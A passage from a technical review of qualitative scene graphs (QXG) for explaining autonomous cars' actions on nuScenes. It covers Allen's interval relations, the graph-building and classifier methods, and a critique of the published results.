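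A model that accepts a long clip may also make little use of the order of its frames. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) gave six open video-language models simulated clips of up to ten seconds and asked simple questions, such as whether the car was driving forwards or backwards. All six answered "forward" every time, including for the 200 clips in which the car was reversing. Drawing a green box around a stationary vehicle, to give the models a fixed reference point, raised one model's score on this question from 50% to 65% but barely helped the rest.

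The information may have been present in the models. Sreeram and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal visual features, and the classifiers could often distinguish the directions almost perfectly. After light retraining, the models answered the forward-or-backward question correctly on all the held-out clips. But the study had no control with single or shuffled frames, so the classifiers and the retrained models may have used cues in individual images instead of the motion.

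These models were fairly small, and the newest did better on some questions after seeing one example of each answer. The result matters for explanation because a heat map could highlight the stationary vehicle in every frame, suggesting that the model had tracked its change in size, even if the model would have answered "forward" regardless. Playing the clip backwards would reveal this, because the answer would stay the same.

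### What a long explanation needs

An explanation of several seconds of driving first has to establish which detections are the same object. The Tempe timeline makes sense because its readers know that the "vehicle", the "other" object and the "bicycle" were all the same woman. The explanation then has to describe relations, such as her being to the left of the car's lane and then inside it. It also has to state how these relations change, because someone standing in the left lane and someone walking through it can have the same position in a single frame.

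An explanation with all of this may still be unfaithful. "She was crossing into the car's lane" is true of the scene in Tempe, but the software failed to predict this for most of the 5.6 seconds. To explain the car's behaviour, the investigators had to compare her actual path with the predicted ones.

The last requirement is selection, which applies to graphs as much as to heat maps. Belmecheri and colleagues count about 55 objects in an average nuScenes scene, which makes 1,485 pairs. If every object stayed in view for all 40 frames, the graph would hold 59,400 relations, not far short of the 80,000 attention weights. For the Tempe timeline, the investigators followed one pedestrian and described her only at the moments when her label or predicted path changed.

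## Building a qualitative graph of a 20-second scene

A Qualitative Explainable Graph has a node for every tracked object in a scene and an edge between any two objects that appear together in at least one frame. Each edge has an entry for every frame the two objects share, which describes in categories how they were placed relative to each other. The entries on an edge, in frame order, form a relation chain. For the pedestrian who walks towards the road for eight seconds, the edge to the ego vehicle would have about sixteen entries, one for each labelled nuScenes frame.

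Belmecheri and colleagues in Oslo and Montpellier published the first version in 2023. It recorded only relative position. In 2024 they added categories for distance, movement and direction.

All these categories come from qualitative calculi. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) explains that such a calculus uses a finite set of relations to describe an infinite range of situations and has rules for reasoning about them. One of the simplest has three relations between points on a line: before, equal and after. Its converse rule turns "x is before y" into "y is after x". Its composition rule combines "x is before y" and "y is before z" into "x is before z".

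### Allen's intervals and rectangle algebra

The positions in the graph build on a calculus that the computer scientist James Allen introduced in 1983 for intervals of time. It has 13 relations between two intervals, X and Y:

| X's relation to Y | Meaning | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| precedes | X ends before Y starts | preceded by |
| meets | X ends exactly where Y starts | met by |
| overlaps | X starts before Y and ends inside it | overlapped by |
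| starts | Both start together and X ends first | started by |
| during | X lies inside Y and touches neither end | contains |
| finishes | X starts later and both end together | finished by |
| equals | Both start and end together | equals |

There are exactly 13 because each end of X can fall in five places: before Y, at Y's start, inside Y, at Y's end or after Y. X cannot end before it starts, so there are 15 combinations. The two that put both ends of X at Y's start or both at Y's end are impossible, because X would have no length.

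Rectangle algebra applies these relations to the objects' boxes, seen from above. It treats each box as a rectangle with sides parallel to the x and y axes, so each box covers one interval on each axis. Two Allen relations, one per axis, describe the position of one rectangle relative to another, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of relations. For example, if x runs across the road from left to right and y runs forward along it, a relation of (overlaps, precedes) from car A to car B means that A is behind B and slightly to its left.

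In practice, only 36 of the 169 pairs matter. Seven of the 13 relations on each axis require two edges to line up exactly, which measured positions almost never do unless someone rounds them. The other six relations on each axis give 6 × 6 = 36 pairs.

Axis-aligned rectangles fit a turning car badly. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, at 45 degrees to the axes, needs a box about 4.6 metres on each side, and a person beside its door can fall inside that box. In one nuScenes scene, the graph placed a stationary pedestrian inside the ego vehicle's box. Belmecheri and colleagues treat this as a possible problem with the car's spatial awareness, but the box could be the cause if the axes were not aligned with the car.

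### Distance, movement and direction

The 2024 graph adds three more calculi. One covers distance, which *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) divides into four categories, from "very close" to "very far", using three thresholds on the distance between the centres of two boxes. Measuring from the centres makes long vehicles seem further away. When a 12-metre bus and a 4.5-metre car are touching bumper to bumper, their centres are still more than 8 metres apart.

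The movement categories come from the basic trajectory calculus, which describes two moving objects, k and l, with three symbols. In *QTC3D* (2014), the first symbol is − if k is moving towards l, + if it is moving away and 0 if its distance stays the same. The second symbol describes l's movement relative to k in the same way. The third compares their speeds, with − if k is slower, + if it is faster and 0 if the speeds are equal. This makes 27 relations, and *A Trajectory Calculus for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Using Answer Set Programming* (2018) gives the same number. Unlike the other calculi, this one needs two frames, because a single frame contains no movement.

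For direction, the star calculus divides the space around an object into four quarters, such as north-east and north-west.

### A car ahead at two moments

Suppose the axes move with the ego vehicle, whose box runs from 0 to 2 metres on the x axis and from 0 to 4.5 metres on the y axis. The box of a car ahead runs from 0.2 to 2.1 on the x axis and from 16.5 to 21 on the y axis. One second later, its x values are the same, but it runs from 11.5 to 16 on the y axis. The gap between the two vehicles has shrunk from 12 metres to 7.

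On the x axis, the ego vehicle's interval starts first and ends inside the other car's, so the relation is "overlaps". On the y axis, the ego vehicle's interval ends before the other car's begins, so the relation is "precedes". Both relations hold at both moments. The table uses made-up distance thresholds of 5, 20 and 50 metres.

| Type of relation | First moment | One second later |
|---|---|---|
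| Position | (overlaps, precedes) | (overlaps, precedes) |
| Distance between centres | Close (16.5 m) | Close (11.5 m) |
| Direction of the car ahead | North-east | North-east |
| Movement | Needs an earlier frame | Car ahead is approaching |

Only the movement relation records that the gap is closing. If the threshold had been 15 metres instead of 20, the distance label would also have changed, from "far" to "close". The thresholds therefore affect which events an explanation can mention.

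None of the categories indicates how urgent the situation is. At the current closing speed of 5 metres per second, the cars will collide in 1.4 seconds. At half a metre per second, the ego vehicle would have 14 seconds, but the relation would still be "approaching".

The movement relation also depends on the coordinates. If the axes are fixed to the road, a car following another moves towards it while the car ahead moves away, whether or not the gap is closing, and only the speed symbol distinguishes the two cases. Axes that move with the ego vehicle show the closing gap directly, but they make a parked car and a slowly moving one look alike, since both approach. Belmecheri and colleagues' example of a car approaching a static pedestrian suggests that they use road coordinates.

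The graph can be too sensitive to small shifts in position. If the car ahead were 30 centimetres further left, its box would run from −0.1 to 1.8 on the x axis. Its position would become (overlapped by, precedes) and its direction north-west, although the risk to the ego vehicle would be practically the same. A 30-centimetre error in the car's measured position would have the same effect.

### The algorithm, frame by frame

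The algorithm, QXG-Builder, starts with an empty graph and repeats these steps for each frame:

1. Detect the objects in the frame and match them to objects from earlier frames.
2. Add a node for each new object.
3. Take every pair of objects in the frame and find the relation that holds between them in each calculus.
4. Add these relations to the pair's edge, marked with the frame number.

The algorithm finds relations with GEQCA (Generic Qualitative Constraint Acquisition), a method that learns them from answers to yes-or-no questions. GEQCA starts with every relation that might hold between two objects. Each question is whether a particular relation holds, and if the answer is no, GEQCA removes that relation. The method was designed for a human to answer the questions, but here a program answers them using the boxes.

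Belmecheri and colleagues (2023) work through four frames from nuScenes. The first contains the ego vehicle and two other vehicles, o₂ and o₃, which makes three pairs. A fourth vehicle, o₄, appears in the second frame, so the second and third frames have six pairs each. o₃ is gone by the fourth frame, which leaves three pairs. The finished graph has four nodes, six edges and 18 entries.

The relation chain on the edge between the ego vehicle and o₃ records a change that no single frame shows. The relation is (precedes, preceded by) in the second frame and (contains, preceded by) in the third. On the x axis, o₃ has gone from lying entirely beyond the ego vehicle's box to lying entirely within its span.

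### Time and storage

Belmecheri and colleagues ran the 2023 version on 850 annotated nuScenes scenes, with separate graphs for the lidar and each of the six cameras. The lidar graphs were the largest, with 76 objects on average. On an ordinary computer, building a graph took 1.7 milliseconds per frame on average and never more than 40, easily fast enough for the dataset's two labelled frames per second.

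They compare these times with a brute-force program that checks all 169 relations for every pair and takes 253.4 milliseconds per lidar frame. Their method is about 150 times faster than this program, but the program is needlessly slow. If a program knows the coordinates of two boxes, it can work out their relation with a few comparisons of their edges instead of checking 169 possibilities.

The sensor data for all the scenes took up 43.3 gigabytes, and the graphs took up 3 gigabytes. The savings shrink in crowded scenes. The lidar data for one scene takes up about 25 megabytes however many objects the scene contains, whereas the number of object pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. For four scenes with 50, 100, 150 and 230 objects, the savings were 98%, 92%, 81% and 55%. Belmecheri and colleagues estimate that above about 358 objects, the graph would be larger than the lidar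 data.

The graph saves space by discarding the sensor data, which an investigator may still need. It is larger than the list of boxes it is computed from. With four numbers per box, 76 objects over 40 frames need at most 12,160 numbers, and those numbers determine every position in the graph. The graph is therefore worth building only if people or programs can use categories more easily than coordinates.

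The evidence on speed is less clear when all four calculi are used. In the longer of their two 2024 papers, Belmecheri and colleagues conclude that the graph can be built in real time only for scenes with no more than 50 to 100 objects. But *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper on the same method, reports less than 50 milliseconds for frames with 160 objects. Both papers used lidar views of 850 nuScenes scenes. The longer paper's limit applies to a whole scene, which usually contains more objects than any one of its frames, so the different ways of counting make the disagreement larger.

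### The length of the full graph

The limit of 59,400 relations for a scene with 55 objects rises further in the lidar graphs, which average 76. That many objects make 2,850 pairs, and 85% of the pairs have an edge. Over 40 frames, this allows up to

2,850 × 0.85 × 40 = 96,900 relation labels

for position alone, which is more than the 80,000 attention weights of Kim and Canny's model. Adding the other three calculi could multiply the number by four.

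Most graphs contain fewer labels than this upper limit, because two objects get an edge even if they appear together in only one frame. Most lidar frames contain between 10 and 40 objects. A scene with 10 objects in every frame would have 1,800 position labels, already far too many for a passenger to read, and a scene with 40 would have 31,200.

One solution is to keep only recent frames, as Belmecheri and colleagues suggest for live use. But a graph of five frames covers only about two seconds of driving, so it would lose most of the pedestrian's walk, as a driving model with a short input window does. The alternative is to keep the whole graph and select a few relation chains from it. Belmecheri and colleagues train action classifiers on the graph for this purpose.

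### Supplied boxes and missing traffic lights

The 2023 experiments used the human-checked boxes and object identities supplied with nuScenes, so the results don't show how accurate the graph would be with a car's own detections. In *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that missing or incorrect detections would carry through to the final predictions. The times reported in 2023 also leave out detection and tracking, which Belmecheri and colleagues estimate would take no more than 100 milliseconds per frame.

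A single error can affect many entries. If a detector misses one object in a frame with 40, the graph loses 39 pairs for that frame. If it reports a car that isn't there, the graph gains 40 pairs. When a tracker gives a pedestrian a new identity, nothing in the graph shows that the old and new nodes are the same person.

In *Detection of Dangerous Driving Event Using Qualitative Spatial Reasoning from the Video*, Takahashi and Yamaguchi did use a real detector, on footage from dashcams and a simulator. They turned its bounding boxes into qualitative relations and wrote logical rules to recognise when a car cuts in. The rules found all 12 cut-ins by cars already ahead and 8 of the 11 by overtaking cars. This is encouraging, but the researchers marked the lane lines by hand and assumed a nearly straight road with two lanes.

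The QXG doesn't include lanes. It also leaves out traffic lights and road signs, as Belmecheri and colleagues acknowledge. If the ego vehicle stops for a red light near a pedestrian, the graph includes the pedestrian but not the light. A method that searches the graph for the cause of the stop will either pick the wrong cause or find none.

Without lane information, the positions are also ambiguous. On a straight road, (overlaps, precedes) usually means that a car is ahead in the same lane. On a bend, it can describe a car parked beside the road, while the car the ego vehicle is following is off to one side.

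A language model can hide such gaps by filling them in. Belmecheri and colleagues gave the graph of their four-frame scene to ChatGPT, which wrote that the ego vehicle "closely follows o2 on the same lane". That graph used only rectangle algebra, which records neither lanes nor distances. ChatGPT must have added both details, but a reader would assume they came from the graph.

Other graphs do include the road. *nuScenes Knowledge Graph*, by Mlodzian et al., represents the road elements and participants in each scene, and how they relate to one another. The graph is meant for predicting where road users will go, but the same information would help to explain why a car stopped at a junction.

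### Consistency checks

Belmecheri and colleagues suggest that qualitative reasoning could overcome some perception errors. One method is a consistency check, which Dylla and colleagues describe as deciding whether any arrangement of objects could satisfy all the given relations at once. For example, if the ego vehicle precedes a van along the road, the van precedes a pedestrian, and the pedestrian precedes the ego vehicle, then no arrangement fits and at least one relation is wrong. Belmecheri and colleagues suggest using path consistency, which checks for such conflicts by composing the relations among three objects at a time.

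However, this check would find no conflicts within one frame of a QXG. The algorithm computes every relation from the same set of boxes, so the positions of those boxes satisfy all the relations. If the detector places a pedestrian three metres too far to the left, every relation will be consistent with that wrong position. A conflict can appear only if the relations come from separate sources, such as conflicting camera and lidar detections, or if the check also compares frames.

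Comparing frames might reveal that a tracker has confused two objects, because an object that moves continuously cannot go from preceding another to being preceded by it without passing through the relations in between. But nuScenes has only two labelled frames per second, so in ordinary traffic those relations can occur between frames and go unrecorded. Two oncoming cars, each 4.5 metres long and driving at 50 kilometres per hour, move about 14 metres relative to each other between frames, and they need only 9 metres to pass each other completely.

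Composition can also fill in a missing relation. If the car's lidar shows that the ego vehicle precedes a van, and a roadside camera shows that the van precedes a pedestrian, then the ego vehicle precedes the pedestrian. Often, though, composition leaves more than one possible relation. If the ego vehicle and the pedestrian both precede the van, any of the 13 relations could hold between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian.

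### Inferring hidden objects

A consistency check cannot restore an object that has disappeared from the graph. Abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them, may be able to. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, combine it with tracking. For each frame, their program works as follows:

1. It detects objects and uses the earlier movement of each tracked object to predict where its box should now be.
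2. It measures how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap.
3. It considers different ways of matching them. It can also start, end, pause or resume a track.
4. It requires an explanation for every pause. The object may have gone behind another one, which is possible only if their predicted boxes overlap, or the detector may have missed it.
5. It chooses the hypothesis with the best match between predictions and detections, with penalties for certain events and for starting or ending tracks.

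In one example, a car passes behind a bus. At time step 235 the detector finds the bus but not the car, and the car's predicted box overlaps the bus's box. The program pauses the car's track and infers that the bus is hiding the car. At step 268 a car comes into view from behind the bus, and the program resumes the old track instead of starting a new one.

On the KITTI driving dataset, this reduced the number of times that tracks switched identity from 1,097 to 165 for cars and from 539 to 115 for pedestrians. The baseline was a simple tracker that matched boxes only by their overlap, so a better tracker would leave fewer errors to repair. On another dataset, MOT 2017, identity switches rose slightly, from 779 to 800.

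A QXG built from these tracks could keep one node for a pedestrian who passes behind a van and record "hidden by the van" in the frames where the detector found nobody. This would preserve the relation chain and show an investigator which entries are inferences. Takahashi and Yamaguchi already distinguish an object hidden by another from one that is absent.

The inferences can be wrong. With abduction, false detections on KITTI rose from 785 to 1,311 for cars and from 1,261 to 1,899 for pedestrians. Suchan and colleagues also estimate where a hidden object will reappear by assuming that it keeps moving as before. If a pedestrian stopped behind the van, the graph would therefore show them in the wrong place, still walking towards the road.

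Abduction is also slow in crowded scenes. In a test with artificial data, it took 31 milliseconds per frame with 10 tracks, 512 with 50 and about four seconds with 100. At two frames per second, 50 tracks would be slightly too many for a car to process live, but an investigator could still use the method after a crash.

This method might not have kept track of the woman in Tempe either. It matches a detection to a track only if both have the same type, and Uber's software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". A program with the same rule could have started a new track each time her label changed, unless it treated those labels as compatible.

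## Using the qualitative graph to explain a car's actions

Explaining why a car stopped from a graph with tens of thousands of relations requires picking out the few that matter. In the longer of their two 2024 papers, Belmecheri and colleagues do this with a classifier that scores the relations between the ego vehicle and each object around it. The object with the highest score becomes the explanation. The classifier receives only five labelled frames, which span two seconds. The same researchers had said that image-based explanations can hardly be used for sequences more than twice that long. They call the results "post-hoc rationalizations" because the method has no access to the reasoning of the driver, whether human or machine.

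### From movement to a named object

The method has five steps:

1. Label the action. nuScenes does not come with action labels, so a program assigns one of five (stop, accelerate, cruise, steer left, steer right) based on the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turning.
2. Take the five frames that end with the action, and pair the ego vehicle with every other object in them.
3. Turn each pair's relation chain into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which encodes the relations in each frame.
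4. Score each vector with a classifier trained on that action.
5. Name the pair with the highest score as the explanation.

For the pedestrian walking towards the road, the vector might encode "far, far, close, close, close" for distance and "approaching" for movement in every frame. If the pair with the pedestrian scored 0.8 and the pair with a parked van scored 0.2, the pedestrian would be the explanation for the car's action.

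The classifiers learn from relation chains labelled with actions, and every pair in a scene gets the same label. When the ego vehicle stops for a pedestrian, its relation chains with the pedestrian, a van parked behind it and a car on the far side of the junction all become examples of "stop". A classifier can learn from these examples which relations usually accompany a stop, but the training data doesn't identify which object caused it.

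The action labels have problems of their own. With v for velocity, a for acceleration and small thresholds ε₁ and ε₂, two of the published rules are:

stop: |v| < ε₁ and |a| < ε₂

accelerate: |a| > 0 and (|v| > ε₁ or |v| ≈ 0)

The bars mean that the rule uses only the size of each quantity, not its direction. A car that is braking hard has a large |a|, so the rule labels it "accelerate". The label changes to "stop" only once the car is almost motionless. If the car then waits ten seconds, most of the five-frame sequences labelled "stop" contain none of the braking.

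### Relation chains in household videos

*Towards Explainable Action Recognition by Salient Qualitative Spatial Object Relation Chains* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) had already explained actions by their most important relation chain, using videos of people doing household tasks. These chains record only changes in a relation. When a car parks, for example, its relation to the parking space goes from "disconnected" to "partially overlapping" to "included", however long each stage lasts.

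A single change can be ambiguous. A car that starts to overlap a parking space may be parking, or it may just be clipping the corner. If the overlap then turns into inclusion, it is almost certainly parking. Hua and colleagues therefore score each chain in the context of the others. They list the chains in a video clip as a vector x, with 1 for each chain that occurs and 0 for each that does not. The score of chain i is

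sᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the learned number Mᵢⱼ measures how much the presence of chain j adds to the importance of chain i. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses the weighted chains to recognise the action.

Hua and colleagues also checked their explanations on 551 videos from a dataset that lists the changes in relations that define seven of its ten actions. The highest-scoring chain was one of the listed ones for 61.6% of the videos, compared with 53.6% for the better of two simpler methods. At least one of the top five chains was correct for 84.1% of the videos.

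The 2024 driving method scores each pair without regard to the others and has no list of correct explanations to compare with. Its task is also harder. A hand touching a box is part of picking the box up, so a chain that describes the contact shows that the action is happening. A pedestrian's approach is not part of braking, so a chain that explains the braking has to identify its cause.

### Perfect precision without counterexamples

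Belmecheri and colleagues trained their classifiers on 595 nuScenes scenes and tested them on another 255. They recommend one-class classifiers, which learn what is normal for one action and mark everything else as unusual. They prefer the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the training examples at random points and treats an example as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

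They report recall, the share of real examples of an action that the classifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted examples that are real. The table gives the recall of isolation forests and of another type of classifier, the one-class support vector machine (SVM). Some columns come from a transfer test, in which they trained the classifiers on scenes from one city and tested them on scenes from the other.

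| Action | Isolation forest, both cities | Isolation forest, Singapore to Boston | Isolation forest, Boston to Singapore | SVM, both cities | SVM, Singapore to Boston | SVM, Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 88.8% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 62.5% | 93.2% |
| Accelerate | 90.3% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 87.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 99.4% |
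| Steer right | 92.0% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Steer left | 92.5% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.5% | 57.2% | 93.2% |

Precision is 100% in every case, for all four types of classifier they tried. They interpret this as high accuracy, but a test set containing only positive examples would produce the same figure. Suppose the "stop" classifier receives 1,000 chains from stops and accepts 877. Its recall is 87.7%, and its precision is 100% because there was nothing it could wrongly accept. If it also received 1,000 chains from other actions and accepted 877 of those, its precision would fall to 50%. On the positive-only test, a program that accepted every chain would score 100% on both measures.

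The paper describes no test chains from other actions. The shorter 2024 paper by Belmecheri and colleagues gives a different account of the same kind of experiment. It reports identical precision and recall, and attributes this to the one-class setting and the large number of test cases. But precision and recall are equal only if the classifier wrongly accepts as many chains as it wrongly rejects, and neither condition guarantees this.

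High recall can also result from a classifier's settings. The researchers used the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library. With these settings, the elliptic envelope, one of their four classifiers, treats the most unusual 10% of its training examples as outliers. It should therefore accept about 90% of similar new examples, whatever they contain, and its recall was between 88.4% and 92.2%.

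The same doubt applies to the transfer test between Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, and Boston, where it keeps to the right. The isolation forests' recall fell by less than six percentage points for every action, and Belmecheri and colleagues conclude that qualitative relations carry over between regions. But a right turn crosses oncoming traffic in Singapore but not in Boston, so a classifier that had learned what right turns look like in one city should find many of the other city's right turns unusual. The steady recall may mean that the isolation forests accept almost anything. The SVM, by contrast, accepted 36.6% of Boston's stops after training in Singapore and 99.4% of Singapore's stops after training in Boston.

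### Choosing between five actions

Belmecheri and colleagues ran a second experiment that does include counterexamples. Here, a single classifier receives a relation chain and has to choose which of the five actions it came from. These are the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees:

| Action | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 24.7% | 1.6% |
| Accelerate | 22.0% | 50.5% |
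| Stop | 39.3% | 27.1% |
| Steer right | 26.8% | 43.8% |
| Steer left | 23.7% | 0.9% |

Average recall is 27%, and guessing at random would give 20%. The other four classifiers averaged between 21% and 29%.

Recall and precision together depend on how common each label was, so the figures also imply that nearly half of the examples were "accelerate", roughly a third were "steer right", and about 1% each were "cruise" and "steer left". Always answering "accelerate" would therefore have been correct nearly half the time, while the random forest was correct about a quarter of the time.

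Real traffic does not contain dozens of right turns for every left turn, so the labelling is probably wrong. The published rules may explain why. "Steer left" requires the magnitude of the turning rate to be below a negative number, but a magnitude is never negative. The program must have done something slightly different, since it found some left turns, but it may have labelled many others as right turns. The shortage of cruising also fits the rules, because a moving car's acceleration is almost never exactly zero.

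Belmecheri and colleagues blame the poor results on noise. A car in a traffic jam is surrounded by stationary vehicles whether it is stopping, cruising or steering, so those vehicles' relation chains do not help to distinguish the actions. They consider noise less of a problem for one-class classifiers, which do not have to tell actions apart. But an explanation of a stop should identify what made the car stop instead of driving on, and relations that are equally common in both cases cannot do that.

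Choosing the action from a single pair is a harsh test, because most objects in a scene have no effect on the ego vehicle. Even a perfect method could not infer from a parked van that the car was stopping for a pedestrian. A fairer test would compare the highest-scoring pair in each scene with a labelled cause.

### Typical pairs and unusual pairs

A one-class classifier measures how normal a relation chain is for an action, and it is not obvious whether the best explanation is the most normal pair or the least normal one. Belmecheri and colleagues use both. In their description of the method, a high score means that a pair fits the action and so explains it. By that rule, a parked car beside the road could easily be chosen to explain a stop, because parked cars are present at many stops. A child running towards the lane might score low because such events are rare in nuScenes.

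The isolation forest trained on nuScenes was tested on two invented situations described as graphs. One had a pedestrian on a crossing, and the other had two pedestrians, one of whom suddenly moved towards the lane. In both, the isolation forest attributed the car's stop to the pedestrians' behaviour.

In their real scenes, however, they highlight the unusual pairs. When the ego vehicle accelerated with two pedestrians standing very close on its left, the classifier marked the pedestrians as atypical. That would be a useful warning, but it does not explain why the car accelerated. When the ego vehicle stopped, one of the two findings was that two parked cars were unusually close to each other. It is hard to see how that could have caused the stop.

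In a more convincing example from the shorter paper, the ego vehicle stops at a junction in a car park and the method highlights an approaching car. Like the other examples, this one shows at most that the explanation is plausible.

### Two seconds of a 20-second graph

Belmecheri and colleagues presented the QXG in 2023 as a way to interpret scenes longer than four seconds. The graph stores all 20 seconds of a nuScenes scene, but the action explanations use only two seconds of it. For the pedestrian who walks towards the road for eight seconds, the method would use less than three metres of the walk.

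They chose five frames because earlier research had used between three and ten to predict driving actions. However, the time five frames span depends on the frame rate. It is two seconds at nuScenes' labelling rate, but only a fifth of a second at the 20 frames per second of Kim and Canny's training footage.

Two seconds may well be enough to explain many stops. The relation chain would show that the pedestrian was approaching, which a heat map of a single image cannot. But the four-second limit is an objection to using heat maps for the same task only if two seconds are too short, and in that case the graph explanations are inadequate too.

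The window could be longer, but the feature vector grows with every frame. Sixteen frames would need about three times as many features as five, and the classifier would probably need more training examples. Recording only the changes, as Hua and colleagues do, might avoid this. The pedestrian's sixteen distance labels could shrink to "far, close, very close". This chain would cover the whole walk but leave out how long each stage lasted.

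### Finding the objects that people consider relevant

In 2025, Belmecheri and colleagues tested the graph against human judgement. The task was to find the objects in nuScenes scenes that annotators for another dataset, DriveLM, had marked as relevant. The test used 2,465 graphs, all from scenes with at least one marked object.

The earlier classifiers process one pair of objects at a time, so they cannot account for a pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a van. The new model is a graph neural network. It gives each object a vector for its type, then repeatedly updates that vector with information from the objects that share an edge with it. After two rounds, the pedestrian's vector can reflect both the pedestrian's position and the van's. The network then combines three vectors, for the ego vehicle, the other object and the relations between them, to predict whether the object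 is relevant.

Only about one in 26 pairs in the data is relevant. A model trained in the ordinary way can do well by rejecting nearly everything, so the researchers gave the relevant pairs more weight in training. The last column of the table, calculated from recall and precision, is the number of objects the model flags for each relevant one in the data.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Objects flagged per relevant object |
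|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 87.1% | 63.2% | 17.6% | 27.3% | 3.6 |
| Random forest | 70.8% | 71.9% | 8.8% | 15.7% | 8.1 |
| AdaBoost | 71.9% | 74.7% | 9.4% | 16.8% | 7.9 |
| Graph network, ordinary training | 96.2% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 11.7% | 0.1 |

AdaBoost, like the random forest, combines many simple classifiers and processes one pair at a time. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since the model with the highest accuracy (last row) misses 93% of the relevant objects.

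In a scene with 26 objects, one of them relevant, the graph network would flag between three and four, and the relevant one would be among them 63% of the time. Picking the same number at random would find it about 14% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that qualitative relations contain useful information about which objects matter. The surrounding objects also seem to help, because the network flags less than half as many objects as the pair-based models. Belmecheri and colleagues write that the network improved on both of those models in every measure, but its recall is lower than either model's.

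The result is still weak as an explanation. More than four out of five flagged objects are ones that the annotators did not mark. Unlike the 2024 classifiers, the network also does not take the car's action into account, so it finds objects that people consider relevant in general, not the reason for a particular stop. Gupta and colleagues compared human judgement with the effect of removing vehicles and showed that the two can differ widely.

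Using the network also loses some of the graph's main advantage. A person can follow a decision tree, at least in principle, but Belmecheri and colleagues acknowledge that the network's internal workings are "somewhat opaque".

### Equally good models with different reasons

Naming an object is only part of an explanation, because an engineer would also want to know which of its relations mattered, such as its distance or movement. Spieker and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on which model one trains. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well.

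The study used 2,131 nuScenes scenes, each with five frames, and trained two kinds of model to predict the ego vehicle's action. One hundred were pair-based models made of decision trees, all within 2% of each other in performance. The others were graph networks, of which the study trained 116 and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. Within each kind, the models differed only in the random choices made during training.

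To find the relevant object, they chose the highest-scoring pair for the tree models. For the graph networks, they used integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested on images. In effect, they made a heat map over the objects in the graph. They then used Shapley values to rank about 40 features of the chosen object by importance, and measured how well the models' rankings agreed with Kendall's W:

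W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of features, and S measures how far apart the features' total ranks are. Suppose three models rank distance, movement and position. If all three agree on the order, the total ranks are 3, 6 and 9. Their average is 6, so S = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W = 1. If one model reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S = 2 and W = 0.11.

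The average was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. These figures correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.31 and 0.04 between pairs of models, so one graph network's ranking of the features would be almost no help in predicting another's.

When Spieker and colleagues counted only the models that had identified the right object, agreement appeared to rise to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. Part of this rise may be an artefact of counting fewer models. Random rankings from m models give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 models but 0.14 for seven. If only a few networks were right about a scene, W would rise without any real agreement, and with a single network it would always be 1. The highest value for the networks was 1.00, which Spieker and colleagues interpret as perfect agreement.

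The disagreement may also be less serious than it looks. An object that is "close" in one frame is usually still "close" half a second later, so one model may rely on the distance in the fourth frame and another on the distance in the fifth. Their rankings would then differ even though the reason was practically the same. The models agreed much more on the few most important features. Because W compares rankings of features, it does not measure how often two models' explanations identified different objects.

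Spieker and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is inherent in the problem. Two kinds of model and one dataset are not enough to establish that, but they are right to warn that an explanation may change when a model is retrained. An investigator who trains one model might report that the pedestrian's distance was decisive, then retrain it with a different random seed and find that the pedestrian's direction was decisive instead. Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for a consensus among many models, or treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

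### Rules that can find no cause

Unless it has a minimum score, a method that names the highest-scoring pair will name one even if the car stopped for something outside the graph. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Cause Determination in Road Scene Understanding*, replace the classifier with hand-written rules that can also return no result. They write that their earlier QXG method could identify objects and actions but not compute the causes of the ego vehicle's actions.

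The CAIDLOGIC program looks back over a set number of frames and checks each object against patterns such as "a stopped vehicle in front". Its logic has four values: true, false, both (the evidence conflicts) and neither (there is no evidence). If a pattern holds in one frame and fails in the next, the program combines true and false into "both". A frame with no evidence leaves the earlier value unchanged.

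The researchers tried the program on ten randomly chosen nuScenes scenes, with a window of ten frames, about five seconds. It handles only one action, standing still on a straight course. In three scenes, it found a clear cause, always a stopped vehicle ahead. In a fourth, the only candidate was a traffic cone with the value "both", very close to the car. In a fifth, it found two stopped vehicles as clear causes and a barrier as an uncertain one. In the remaining five, it found nothing.

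In all ten scenes, these results matched the causes the researchers had identified by hand. But the researchers had looked for those causes in the graph, so the match shows that the program applies its rules correctly, not that it finds the real causes. Some of the five unexplained stops may have been at red lights, which the original graph leaves out. Reporting "no cause found" is still more useful to an investigator than naming the nearest pedestrian as the cause, because it gives them a reason to check the camera footage.

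### Explanations from outside the car

All these methods use only the movements of the ego vehicle and the objects around it, so they would give the same answer for PilotNet and Uber's software if the movements were the same.

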